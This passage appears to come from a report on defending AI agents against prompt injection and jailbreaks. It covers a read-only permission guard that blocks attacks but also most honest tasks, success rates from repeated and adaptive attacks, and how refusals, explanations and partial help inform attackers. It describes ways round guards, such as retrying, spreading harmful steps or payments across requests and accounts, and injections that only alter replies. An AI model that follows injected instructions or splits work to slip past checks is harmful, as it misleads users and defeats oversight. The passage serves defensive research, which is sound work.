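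The number of honest tasks lost depended on what the work required. Agents lost none in telecom, because honest tasks there rarely involved changing a record. In travel, finance and legal work, they completed no honest tasks. Direct attacks in those three areas never succeeded either, but this is little evidence that the agents could detect attacks, because an agent that cannot book flights cannot book one for an attacker. In the medical application, the policy prevented agents from registering patients, which accounted for half of all the honest tasks lost.

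Sankar and colleagues also measured how often an unguarded agent proposed an action that LeanGuard would have blocked. Excluding the medical application, this happened in 72.6% of runs with an attack and 76.2% of those without one. The policy therefore hardly distinguished attacks from legitimate work, although it did distinguish reading from writing.

This is also why permissions probably mattered more than feedback here. In the customer-service tests described earlier, an agent that learned it needed the customer's confirmation could get it. In the read-only sessions, there was no confirmation to get, so neither an agent that understood the rule nor an attacker who reworded the request could satisfy it. However, the experiment did not include denials without feedback, so it cannot measure what the feedback contributed.

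None of the attacks that still succeeded changed any records. In these 289 runs, the agent made either no permitted tool call (158) or only calls that read information (131). The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false reason for asking for a customer's passport details. For customer-service and travel attacks that depended only on the reply, the success rate fell modestly, from 41.0% to 30.2%. A guard on tool calls can do little about such attacks, so the model's own refusals and a check on its replies are still necessary.

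A narrower permission could recover some of the lost work. LeanGuard can tie a permission to one resource, one operation, a maximum amount and a time period. A customer who wants a flight could allow one booking under a set price, and a hidden instruction to email the customer's records would still fail. The attacker might still get the agent to book the wrong flight within the limit. Sankar and colleagues did not test such permissions on DTap, and they warn that their read-only results overstate the protection that a policy allowing legitimate changes would give.

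### What an attacker learns from each response

The wording of a response matters most in a jailbreak, because the attacker reads every reply and can adjust the next request. In prompt injection, the attacker may learn only whether the stolen data arrived.

An attacker who gets a **bare refusal** learns little except that the attempt failed, but that is enough to know to try again. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran each jailbroken task five times without changing the request and kept the best result, GPT-4o's average score for completing harmful tasks rose from 70.7% to 83.7%.

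Prompt injection also benefits from repetition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate within *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. An attacker gains from persistence, then, but gains less with each extra attempt.

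Safeguards can make an attack less likely to succeed at any number of attempts, but repeated attempts can still raise its chance of success. VentureBeat reports that, in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, an attack without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

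Newer models resist attacks better. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Limiting retries should also help. Codex ends a run after repeated denials, but a malicious user can start another, so a limit that applies across an account's sessions would be harder to evade than one that resets with each session.

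Attackers do even better when they adapt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to pursue 7,826 harmful goals in chat. The attacker obtained 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, counting only those that at least four of five judging models confirmed. Most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive. This suggests that replies contain something useful to an attacker, but the study did not separate bare refusals from explained ones or test agents.

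An **explanation** can also show an attacker why an attempt failed, which was the earlier argument for unexplained denials. Under prompt injection, though, the agent receives the explanation, and in tests by Mou and colleagues it helped the agent resist. It therefore makes sense to explain a suspected injection to the agent in detail, but to say much less to a user who has asked for something clearly malicious.

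**Partial help** gives an attacker pieces to combine with later answers, and with agents those pieces can be actions. More than half of the tasks Kumar and colleagues wrote consisted of browser steps that are usually harmless individually but harmful together. A guard that judges each step separately could allow them all.

The remedy is to judge the steps together. *SoK* (2026), a review that tests defences against nine jailbreaks, judges the agent's whole run rather than a single request and reply. A guard can do something similar by keeping a running total. If an account has a budget of 100 units, a guard that checks only the size of each payment would allow three payments of 40, while one that also counts earlier payments would stop the third. Neither approach helps if the attacker spreads the work over several accounts or products, because no single guard can then check all of it.

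None of the studies cited here compares a bare refusal, an explanation and partial help against the same persistent attacker. Such a test would keep the model, the harmful goals and the number of attempts fixed, and vary only the type of response. It would have to score everything the attacker had gathered by the end, because scoring each reply separately would make partial help look safer than it is. It would also need to include honest users with similar requests, because they lose the most from a bare refusal.
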